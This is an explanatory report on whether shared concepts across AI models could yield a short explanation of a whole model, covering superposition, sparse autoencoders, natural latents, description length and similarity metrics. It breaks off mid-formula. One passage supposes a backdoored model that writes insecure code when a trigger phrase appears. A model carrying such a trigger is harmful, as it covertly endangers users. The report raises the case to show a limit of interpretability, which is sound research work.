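# Whether shared concepts across AI models make a compact explanation of a whole model possible

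## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It aims to restate that computation in terms a person can follow. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts well, but they don't write the rules the model follows.

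Separately trained networks often represent their inputs in similar ways, and some researchers hope that this similarity reflects concepts that people could understand. If models share concepts, people might be able to explain a large model briefly by learning those concepts once and using them to describe each model. Whether shared concepts would be enough for this is an open question, and the answer depends on the meaning of several terms that people use loosely.

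### Activations, features and superposition

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a neural network as a cascade of linear and non-linear maps applied to vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each stage is called a layer. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a non-linear step. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in the tables are called weights; training determines them, and they then stay fixed. The lists that the layers output are called activations, and they change with every input. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations it produces for that input. Convergence is the tendency of separately trained models to form similar representations.

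*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a model, and attributes the difficulty of understanding the model to complexity rather than hidden information. An activation in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number from the list seldom means anything by itself.

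So researchers look for features instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered several definitions of a feature without settling on one. Counting any function of the input is too broad, since "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". Requiring that people understand the feature is too narrow, because AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody has words for yet. They had in mind a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron (one position in the activation list), but conceded that this definition was slightly circular. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field, do make interpretability part of the definition.

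In this report, a feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that someone takes to represent one property of the input or one step of the computation, whether or not a person can name it. If the definition required features to be readable, anyone who found shared features could conclude that they were readable without testing it.

Why a direction? Suppose an activation has only two numbers, so that it is a point on a sheet of paper. If French text pushes the point some distance along one arrow, and a question pushes it along another, then a French question pushes it along both. In general the activation x is a sum of arrows, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

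x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here the w's are the directions and the f's are the strengths. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is a natural format for a network because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with a single weighted sum. That features take this form remains a hypothesis, and some appear to have a geometry more complicated than a single line.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so a layer of 4,000 numbers can hold at most 4,000 features if their directions must all be at right angles. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, so the extra room is potentially enormous. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature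 also picks up a little of the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which one number stores two on/off features. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number means the first is on, a negative number means the second is on, and zero means neither. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is on independently with probability p, a reading with a ReLU recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01 but only 67% when p is 0.25. A purely linear reading never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. Three features fit in a plane similarly, with their arrows 120 degrees apart. When one is on, reading along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0. When all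 three are on equally, the arrows sum to zero.

Superposition thus works when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. It also explains why neurons make poor units of explanation. With more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several unrelated things, and the term for such neurons is polysemantic. (The reverse inference fails. Rotate two perpendicular features by 45 degrees and each neuron responds to both, though the features don't overlap at all.)

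### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, anyone who wants the features has to find their directions without knowing them in advance. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An ordinary autoencoder is a small network that compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and then rebuilds the original from it. An SAE instead turns the original into a longer list that is almost entirely zeros, and rebuilds it from that.

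It works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x from the model, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, adds constants, and sets everything below a threshold to zero. The result, z, may have a million entries, of which perhaps a hundred are not zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

Each column of the table W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The offset b is fixed. Since z is mostly zeros, x̂ is b plus a few of these directions, each scaled by its entry in z.

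SAEs are trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping few entries in z active. For *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) minimised the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty for every non-zero entry in z. A larger penalty leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Lieberum and colleagues call the entries of the dictionary latents, and keep "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. A latent is a candidate for a feature. The researcher picks the number of latents before training, so an SAE with a million latents is no evidence that the model has a million features. The residual, x − x̂, is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.

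### Measuring what the reconstruction misses

The usual measure of the residual is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It is the average squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − mean‖²

Suppose four inputs have activations (2, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it, so the denominator is 1. If an SAE reconstructs the first number perfectly and always returns zero for the second, its squared errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. Dividing by the denominator gives an FVU of 0.5, so half of the variation is unexplained. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. One that does only as well as the mean scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1.

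Some published figures use a different formula. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a similar collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the mean. For the same SAE errors on the four activations above, that formula leaves only 5% unexplained, because the activations are all well away from zero and the formula counts their shared offset as part of what the SAE explains.

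FVU also doesn't measure how the model uses its activations. In the example, later layers might never use the second number, in which case nothing important is missing, or they might use it to determine whether the model answers yes or no. To find out, researchers run the model, replace x with x̂ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers run on x̂, and measure the loss. A language model's loss is a penalty, averaged over a body of text, that is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 1 bit. If the probability drops to one quarter after the substitution, the loss is 2 bits, so the loss increase on substitution is 1 bit.

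Some papers convert this increase into a percentage of "loss recovered", which depends on the baseline. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with x̂ in place, and 10 when the researcher sets the whole activation to zero. Measured against zeroing, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. That percentage is high partly because zeroing an activation does so much damage. If replacing the activation with its average gives a loss of 4, the same SAE recovers 80% against that baseline. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends converting the increase into compute instead, by estimating how much less training compute would have produced a model with the same worsened loss.

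Even a loss increase of zero would not show that the explanation is right. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason. If the reason is persuasive but unrelated to how the system reached its prediction, it may be worse than giving the judge no reason at all.

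Researchers can see every number in a network, but they still have to work out a correct description of it. Matching the network's outputs does not guarantee that a description is faithful, because two programs can sort the same list by different steps. Shi and colleagues therefore treat successful substitution as a weaker claim than mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an account in terms of features to correctly predict what happens under changes it was not fitted to. They place causal tests between the two. In these tests, someone alters a feature and behaviour changes through the pathway that the explanation names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that all measurements of faithfulness are proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that their results can differ across tasks and models.

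### Short, readable and whole

A brief explanation of a whole model has to meet three demands, and it is easy to meet one by giving up another.

A compact explanation has a small description length, which is the number of bits needed to state it in a language agreed beforehand. Without that agreement, one could name the entire model "M" and call that a complete description. A sparse explanation can still be long. For example, if an SAE has a million latents and is trained on activations of 4,000 numbers, specifying which hundred latents are active for one input takes only about 1,500 bits, but the dictionary itself holds four billion numbers. Ten-word labels for the latents would alone take ten million words, roughly a hundred long novels, for a single layer.

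A latent is human-readable if a person can say what makes it active and use that description to predict when it will be active on inputs they haven't seen. Even if each latent is readable, a person may not be able to keep enough of them in mind to follow what they do together. A dictionary also lists the latents without describing how they act on one another, and the computation lies in those interactions. A circuit is a set of connected features or weights that together carry out an identifiable part of that computation.

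"Whole model" is the requirement that people most often drop without saying so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. The second criterion is much easier to meet than the first. Suppose a researcher traces the features that lead a chatbot to refuse three requests. That explains one behaviour on a few prompts, which may be all an engineer needs. A whole-model explanation would also have to cover which of all possible requests the chatbot refuses, and how it translates, writes code and plays chess.

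At the extremes, an explanation of a whole model can be useless because it is too detailed or too vague. A printout of all the weights covers the whole model and is perfectly faithful, but it is as long as the model and nobody can read it. Simon and colleagues make the same point about theories of learning when they say that a map that left out no detail would have to be as large as the territory, and nobody could use it. The explanation "it continues text in a plausible way" is short, readable and true on nearly every input, but it predicts almost nothing specific.

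### From convergence to a short account

The hope that shared concepts will lead to a brief explanation rests on four claims:

1. Separately trained models converge on similar representations.
2. What they converge on is readable by people.
3. The shared, readable part covers most of the computation.
4. The account built from that part is short.

One well-known version of the claim about convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that capable models are approaching one common representation of the world. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a related universality hypothesis, on which similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. They say people want it to be true because findings from small models might then carry over to the largest ones. But none of the four claims implies the next.

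Models could converge on something that nobody can read. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained to do modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Instead of adding and carrying as people would, the network used a Fourier transform, in effect turning the numbers into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. If a thousand separately trained networks had all settled on that method, they would have converged perfectly, but nobody could have read any of them when training ended. Since researchers did eventually work out the method, readability depends partly on the reader's mathematics and patience.

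Now suppose two models that predict star ratings from restaurant reviews share two readable features, one for complaints about the service and one for praise of the food. Most of each model's accuracy might still come from thousands of faint cues in spelling, length and the names of dishes, which differ between the models and which no one has labelled. A person who knew only the shared features would then predict the ratings badly. How much of a model the shared features explain also depends on the unit of measurement. An on/off feature that is active on one input in a million adds only about a millionth to the variance, so leaving it out barely changes the FVU, even if the feature determines the answer on the inputs where it appears.

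An account of a model can have complete coverage and still be long. Two networks might learn to recite the same telephone directory perfectly, with ten million names and a seven-digit number for each. Every entry is readable, the networks agree on all of them, and together the entries account for everything either network does. But if the numbers were assigned at random, there is no rule behind them, and stating them takes about 230 million bits by any method. A network that has learned to multiply has a much shorter explanation, because the rule fits on a page even though the table of products never ends. Agreement between models does not distinguish the two cases, since two networks can share a directory as exactly as they share a rule. Using one list of labels for both networks saves the researcher half the work, but it does not shorten the explanation of either one.

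## What theory says about shared abstractions and the length of an explanation

Whether two networks end up sharing a rule or a directory depends partly on what there is in the world to learn, which is the subject of the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, divided the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have a summary, much smaller than the system itself, that contains everything relevant to predictions about things far away. For example, an astronomer calculating a planet's orbit can replace the star's roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms with one mass and one position. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner arrive at approximately the same summaries.

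Convergence and human-compatibility are close to the claims that models form similar representations and that people can read them. The hypothesis has no counterpart to the claims about coverage and brevity. Abstractability concerns brevity only for one system at a time. The star and each of its planets have short summaries, but a list of summaries for everything described in a language model's training data would still be very long.

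Few people work on the theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the effort at one to ten full-time researchers.

### Natural latents and translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's. It concerns latent variables in the statistician's sense, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain the observations. (The latents in an SAE's dictionary are a different thing.)

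Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each built a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe in two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain those observations with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob happens to use. The theorem assumes that Bob's variable, like Alice's, explains all of the connection between X₁ and X₂. Under that assumption, Alice can be sure exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

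- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let X₁ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a patch on the left, and X₂ the same for a patch on the right. Either patch contains enough molecules to give a precise temperature, so redundancy very nearly holds. Once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about the molecules on the right from those on the left, so mediation holds too.

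Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature and explains the gas with some other quantity. If his quantity did not determine the temperature, then looking at the left patch would reveal the temperature, and this would tell him something new about the right patch. But his quantity was already supposed to explain the whole connection between the patches. So it must determine the temperature, and anyone who has Bob's quantity can calculate Alice's.

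Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the entire left patch, X₁, as his variable, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from it. Alice's variable must then be computable from the left patch alone. Bob could also use the right patch, so Alice's variable must be computable from that patch alone too.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. If the bias was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the two results nearly always agree. The first result starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the second batch of flips reduces that to 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

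An interpretability researcher with a human concept is in Alice's position, and a network's activations take the place of Bob's variable. If the network predicts the second half of a text from the first half as well as possible, its activations on the first half must contain all the information there that helps predict the second. The activations therefore mediate between the halves, and any human concept that is natural over the two halves must be recoverable from them. This is a good reason to expect readable concepts inside a capable model.

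But the theorem doesn't limit how much else the activations contain or how hard the translation is to compute. For example, Bob's variable could be the complete list of molecules in the left patch, which takes far more bits to state than a temperature. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the concept lies along a single direction, where an SAE might find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that two agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

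Natural latents also exist only for some ways of dividing up the world. If the patches are too close together, their molecules affect one another in ways that the temperature doesn't capture, and mediation fails. If each patch is a single molecule, redundancy fails, because one molecule's speed is poor evidence of the temperature. The theorem requires the two agents to agree on a division.

### Facts that appear in only a few places

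Temperature is an unusually favourable case because evidence for it is everywhere in the gas. Much of what a language model learns is more like the fact that Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, began in 2014. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses the contest's founding year as an example of a fact that nobody could derive from other knowledge, so a model has to store it to know it.

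Such a fact fails the redundancy condition if every web page counts as a separate part of the world. Redundancy then requires each page alone to determine the year, and if only three pages on the web mention it, almost none of them do. Li puts the uncertainty in a founding year at about 9 bits, since there are around 500 plausible years. A page about something else removes none of that uncertainty, so the condition fails about as badly as it can.

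A more lenient test is to split the web at random into two halves and check whether both contain the fact. For a fact that appears on k pages, the probability that they do is 1 − 2^(1−k), which is zero for one page, 75% for three pages, and more than 99.999% for twenty. So redundancy depends on how often a fact appears, and for facts on only a few pages it also depends on chance.

Even a fact that passes this test is not a natural latent by itself, because the two halves of the web share far more than one founding year, and a variable that mediates between them must carry everything they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a natural latent determines every other quantity that both parts determine. A natural latent over the two halves would therefore have to determine every fact that appears in both halves. It would be the smallest variable that explains the connection between them,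 but it would still be long enough to contain a large encyclopaedia.

The theorem's assumption that the agents make the same predictions also looks doubtful for rare facts. Li reports that in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised researchers and systems that GPT-5.5 hesitated over, and that GPT-5.5 recognised more of them than Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't rule out convergence on rare facts. If two models both answer "2014", both have stored the year in some form. But without the assumption of identical predictions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that one model's way of storing it translates neatly into the other's.

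### Convergence that depends on the learner

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which dates from May 2026, is a more modest alternative. On this view, learners converge because they are under similar pressures, which doesn't require the abstractions to belong to the world. The analogy is with the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which have very different ancestors but developed similar bodies because both needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Their similarity also depended on both starting with a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. On this hypothesis, the abstractions that networks share likewise depend on their data, their architecture and the pressures of training.

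Image classifiers give some support to this. On ordinary photographs, a classifier and a person mostly agree about which things are apples. But if someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the classifier will confidently label the apple a toaster. Its concept of an apple matched the human one only on the kinds of picture that people normally take. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image, the alterations that could still fool them made sense to people. For example, the alteration that made a classifier mistake an elephant for a dinosaur turned the elephant green and gave it spikes. Producing the human-like concept therefore took a constraint on the learner as well as the photographs.

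The two hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when the world stays fixed and the learner changes. Today's large language models are a poor test, since nearly all of them use the transformer architecture, learn to predict the next token, and train on overlapping collections of text, so both hypotheses predict that they will be similar. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data can't fully separate the structure of the world from the human view of it, because people designed the instruments that collected these data and chose where to point them. A defender of natural abstractions may predict that models will converge further as their data broadens in this way, but that convergence could still partly reflect the human view.

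Which hypothesis is right may not matter much at first to someone who only wants to interpret the models, because models that learn from human writing should pick up human concepts either way. But it affects how long a dictionary of shared concepts would stay useful. If the concepts reflect the structure of the world, a dictionary made for today's models should also work for models with new architectures or much heavier reinforcement learning (training by reward), but if they depend on current architectures and training methods, researchers may have to remake it.

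### What convergence does to length

Suppose the stronger hypothesis is true and models converge almost completely. A more exact definition of length helps show what this would imply for the length of an explanation. In the standard definition, which *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) also uses, the agreed language is a programming language. The description length of M, written K(M), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs M. The conditional description length, K(M₂|M₁), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs M₂ given M₁ as input. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, but any working compression method gives an upper bound.

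Here M stands for whatever a faithful account of a model has to specify. M can't be the list of weights, because reordering a layer's neurons, along with their connections, changes the list without changing what the network computes.

Convergence makes K(M₂|M₁) small, so a second model takes few extra bits to describe once the first is known. If the first model takes 10 billion bits and each further model takes 100 million given the first, a hundred models take 19.9 billion bits in total, or about 200 million each. Describing each one separately at 10 billion bits would take about fifty times as many.

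A reader who wants to understand only the second model gets no such saving, because its 100 million bits mean nothing without the 10 billion that they refer to. The similarity in fact guarantees that the second model is long. Anyone who had a short program for M₂ could add the differences and so obtain a short program for M₁. Apart from a small allowance for joining programs together, this gives

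K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) − K(M₁|M₂)

If the differences take 100 million bits in this direction too, the second model needs at least 9.9 billion bits.

The amount of information two models share, in bits, is K(M₂) − K(M₂|M₁). This can't be greater than K(M₂), so two models with 5 billion bits in common must each take at least 5 billion bits to describe. Evidence that models share a lot of content therefore sets a minimum length for their explanations, but not a maximum.

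### The reader's own concepts

A good reply to this argument is that explanations are for people, who already know a lot. If H stands for what the reader knows, the quantity that matters is K(M|H), and convergence on human concepts could make it much smaller than K(M). An SAE direction with 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 64,000 bits to state. A reader who already has a million concepts can pick out any one of them with about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The word "sarcasm" is therefore shorter than the direction by a factor of about 3,000, and it also gives the reader a good idea of when the feature will be active. On this view, compatibility with human concepts shortens an explanation more than convergence between models does, because readers wouldn't already know the alien concepts that two models might share.

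The reply works for the vocabulary of an explanation, but the explanation must also describe how the concepts affect one another. If each of a million concepts influences a hundred others, and each influence takes 20 bits to identify the target and 4 to give the strength, the connections take 2.4 billion bits. The reader will expect some of them, such as a link from Paris to France, and those take few bits to describe. How many of a real model's connections are this predictable is an empirical question.

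It also matters whose knowledge H is. Li describes frontier models as "compressed images of the expert discourse of their era", and no single reader knows all of that. If H is everything people have written, the definition fails, because a network has a very short complete description given its training data, namely the training code and the random numbers it started from. Someone with enough computing power could calculate every weight from these, but a person who read the code would learn almost nothing about how the network translates French. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that the standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

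A more realistic reader has an ordinary memory and a good library. The explanation can leave out the facts in the library, but it must specify which of them the model has learned. With 10 billion candidate facts, a yes or no for each one takes 10 billion bits. Li suggests that models memorise facts above some cutoff in frequency and miss the ones below it. An exact cutoff would make the explanation much shorter. But if the cutoff correctly predicted whether the model had learned a fact for only 95% of the facts, listing the exceptions would still take about 2.9 billion bits. The explanation would also have to include what the model outputs when it gets a fact wrong, which the library won't contain.

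### The floor set by stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of facts a language model holds by training models from scratch on short biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date at random from 67,200 possibilities, birth city from 200, university from 300, major from 100, employer from 263 and pronoun from two.

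Because the choices are random, the bits can be counted exactly by adding the base-2 logarithms of those numbers, which gives about 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. The largest collection had 20 million people, so it contains about 950 million bits without the names.

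As with the random telephone directory, no wording can shorten the description by much. There are 2ⁿ possible tables with n bits of random contents, but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be described in fewer than n − 10 bits.

Models with the GPT-2 architecture stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training. This held across a wide range of model sizes and kinds of data. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the facts the models could retrieve, so the figure doesn't depend on word-for-word recitation.

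Morris and colleagues obtained a higher figure with a different method. They trained small GPT-style models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. For each model, they measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the model than without it, and added data until this difference stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models weren't using most of the extra bits for storage.

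At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 2 gigabytes, which is as much plain text as several thousand long novels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so even a perfect compression of a model filled to capacity would be only four to eight times shorter than the weights themselves.

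These figures are capacities, and a real model may hold less. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact only 100 times, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20, though the models may have used some of the space for the junk. Models that Morris and colleagues trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they were full, then memorised less about each passage as they began to learn general patterns. So the 2-gigabyte minimum applies to an 8-billion-parameter model that is full of arbitrary facts, and nobody has measured the figure for a commercial model. If it were a tenth of that, the facts would still fill hundreds of novels.

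Li's study is evidence that real models use their size in this way. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. According to the Densing Law, general capability per parameter has doubled about every three and a half months. If factual recall had followed that trend, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

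Li concludes that skills such as reasoning compress well and facts do not. The study is a single-author preprint from the company Pine AI. Li discarded any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours the result because it strengthens the link between size and accuracy by itself. This filtering has less effect on the finding that newer models of the same size recall no more facts. That finding matters more here because, if skills take up a shrinking share of a model's weights, the part that a short rule could describe is also shrinking.

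### Describing the scheme without the contents

An explanation of a model could describe how it stores and retrieves facts but leave out the facts themselves, such as 20 million birthdays, because few people who ask how a model works want a list of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's formula for the size of a collection of facts shows what this would save. In a simplified form it has three terms:

bits ≈ (cost of the names) + people × attributes × log₂(values per attribute) + (cost of listing the possible values)

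The last term is the vocabulary. The made-up biographies draw on 863 cities, universities, majors and employers, whose names take about 70,000 bits at ten letters each and 8 bits per letter. The middle term records which person has which value, and it accounts for the 950 million bits. If the reader already knows the names, the explanation can omit the 70,000 bits, but it can save the 950 million only by leaving out the information about each person.

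That leaves the scheme, which for the biographies would be that each person has six attributes, that the employer determines the city of work, and that the model finds an attribute by looking up the name. Earlier research summarised by Li suggests that this lookup might happen in a transformer's feed-forward layers (the ones made of weighted sums and a non-linear step), where some weights respond to a pattern that stands for a name, and others then add a pattern that stands for the attribute. If the model looks up every fact this way, one description of the lookup covers them all and fits on a few pages.

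A reader could use such an account to predict which weight edits would change the birthday the model gives for one person, and to explain why the model does badly on people who rarely appear in its training data. To find out when anyone was born, the reader would still have to consult the table, which in practice means running the model. The scheme therefore falls short of Sharkey and colleagues' stricter criterion, prediction on arbitrary inputs, though it may meet their looser one.

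All of this depends on the entries sharing one mechanism. The biographies contain about 100 million independent facts. If one fact in a thousand used its own mechanism and needed a hundred-word note, the notes would come to ten million words, or another hundred long novels. Real models could have many such exceptions. For example, a model might predict a birthplace from the sound of a surname, or combine a partly stored fact with a likely one.

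A scheme also treats all entries alike, even when only one of them matters. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The model might store the link between the phrase and the behaviour in the same table as the birthdays. An account of the scheme would then correctly describe how that entry works without revealing that it exists.

Gauderis and colleagues propose a definition of interpretability in which these costs appear explicitly. They treat a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, where each box performs some computation and the wires show what feeds into what. The compositional description length of an explanation is then the sum of three costs:

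L = L(wiring) + Σ L(box) + L(interpretation)

The interpretation cost is what it takes to relate the boxes to ideas the reader already has, so it differs between readers. Their rule is to prefer the explanation with the smallest total among those that are faithful enough.

A toy classifier that takes 64 input numbers and scores two animals and two colours shows how boxes and wires add to the length of an explanation. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each diagram element (a box or a wire) takes 16. As a single box, the classifier needs 4 × 64 weights and three diagram elements, for a total of 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an intermediate box that feeds an animal box and a colour box reduces the total to 1,824 bits, but the two tasks are still entangled because both use the same intermediate result. Cutting the unnecessary wire to the colour box reduces the total to 1,744 bits and separates the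 tasks in a way a person would find natural.

Shorter diagrams won't always be easier to read, so Gauderis and colleagues add a parsimony criterion, under which a new diagram is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits in wiring and boxes as it adds in interpretation. They expect shorter diagrams to be easier to interpret most of the time, because they conjecture that people can understand most of the regularities a successful model exploits. Their theorems don't depend on this conjecture. But the ICML workshop paper offers no way to measure how many bits interpretation adds, and it doesn't apply the definition to a trained language model. The total number of bits for a diagram and its interpretation is also only an upper bound on the length of the best explanation. A small total would prove that a model has a short explanation, but a large one might only mean that nobody has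 found the right diagram.

Convergence on human concepts shortens the interpretation part of an explanation, but the lengths of the wiring and box parts depend on the model alone, and a table of stored facts is a box that takes a very long description. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to have enough detail for someone to reconstruct each box it covers, within a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is strict on every input, the explanation must include the whole table. They also allow a loose tolerance on inputs that don't matter for the reader's purpose, and the explanation can then give only the table's scheme. For a full model with 8 billion parameters, the choice of which inputs matter could change the explanation's length by as much as 2 gigabytes.

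## What similarity measurements across models show

Since 2024, most attempts to measure convergence in real models have tested the hypothesis that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when they have different training objectives and learn from different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a capable enough model would recover a representation of the reality that produces them.

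Huh and colleagues drew their first evidence from 78 vision models. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of tasks, then compared how the models in each group represented the same photographs. The most capable models represented the photographs very similarly, while the weak ones varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision with language by giving pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, although it had learned from text alone. They conceded that some pairs of models might never become identical, because their data carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

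### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare two models by running the same inputs through both and checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other. Comparing the activations number by number wouldn't work, because the two models may produce lists of different lengths, and the seventh number in one list has no particular connection with the seventh in the other.

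Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they listed the k closest other inputs according to each model, counted how many appeared on both lists, and divided by k. The score is the average over all inputs. As a tiny example, suppose that a vision model and a language model each place four captioned pictures along a line:

| | Wolf | Dog | Cat | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
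| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Language model | 0 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

With k = 1, the wolf's nearest neighbour in both models is the dog, the cat's is the dog, and the bus's is the cat. The models disagree only about the dog, which is nearest to the wolf in one and to the cat in the other, so the overlap score is 3/4. Random guessing would give 1/3 on average. The score doesn't measure how far apart the items are, so moving the bus to 1,000 in either model would leave the score at 3/4.

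Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does take account of distance. For each model, subtract the average activation from every activation. Then, for every pair of inputs, multiply the two activations entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a large number when they point the same way. This produces one table of similarities per model. CKA measures how nearly proportional the two tables are, from 0 to 1. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per input, the formula is

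CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the result.

When each activation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0.98 for the four pictures. Without the bus, it falls to 0.75. The bus is far from the animals in both models, and that one contrast almost hides how differently they represent the dog.

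### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two models can get a high score without having anything in common. If a model is wide and the test uses few inputs, the activations are nearly at right angles to one another, so its table of similarities has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. Any two tables of that kind look alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA when someone pairs the inputs at random:

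chance CKA = √(P₁ · P₂) ÷ (n − 1)

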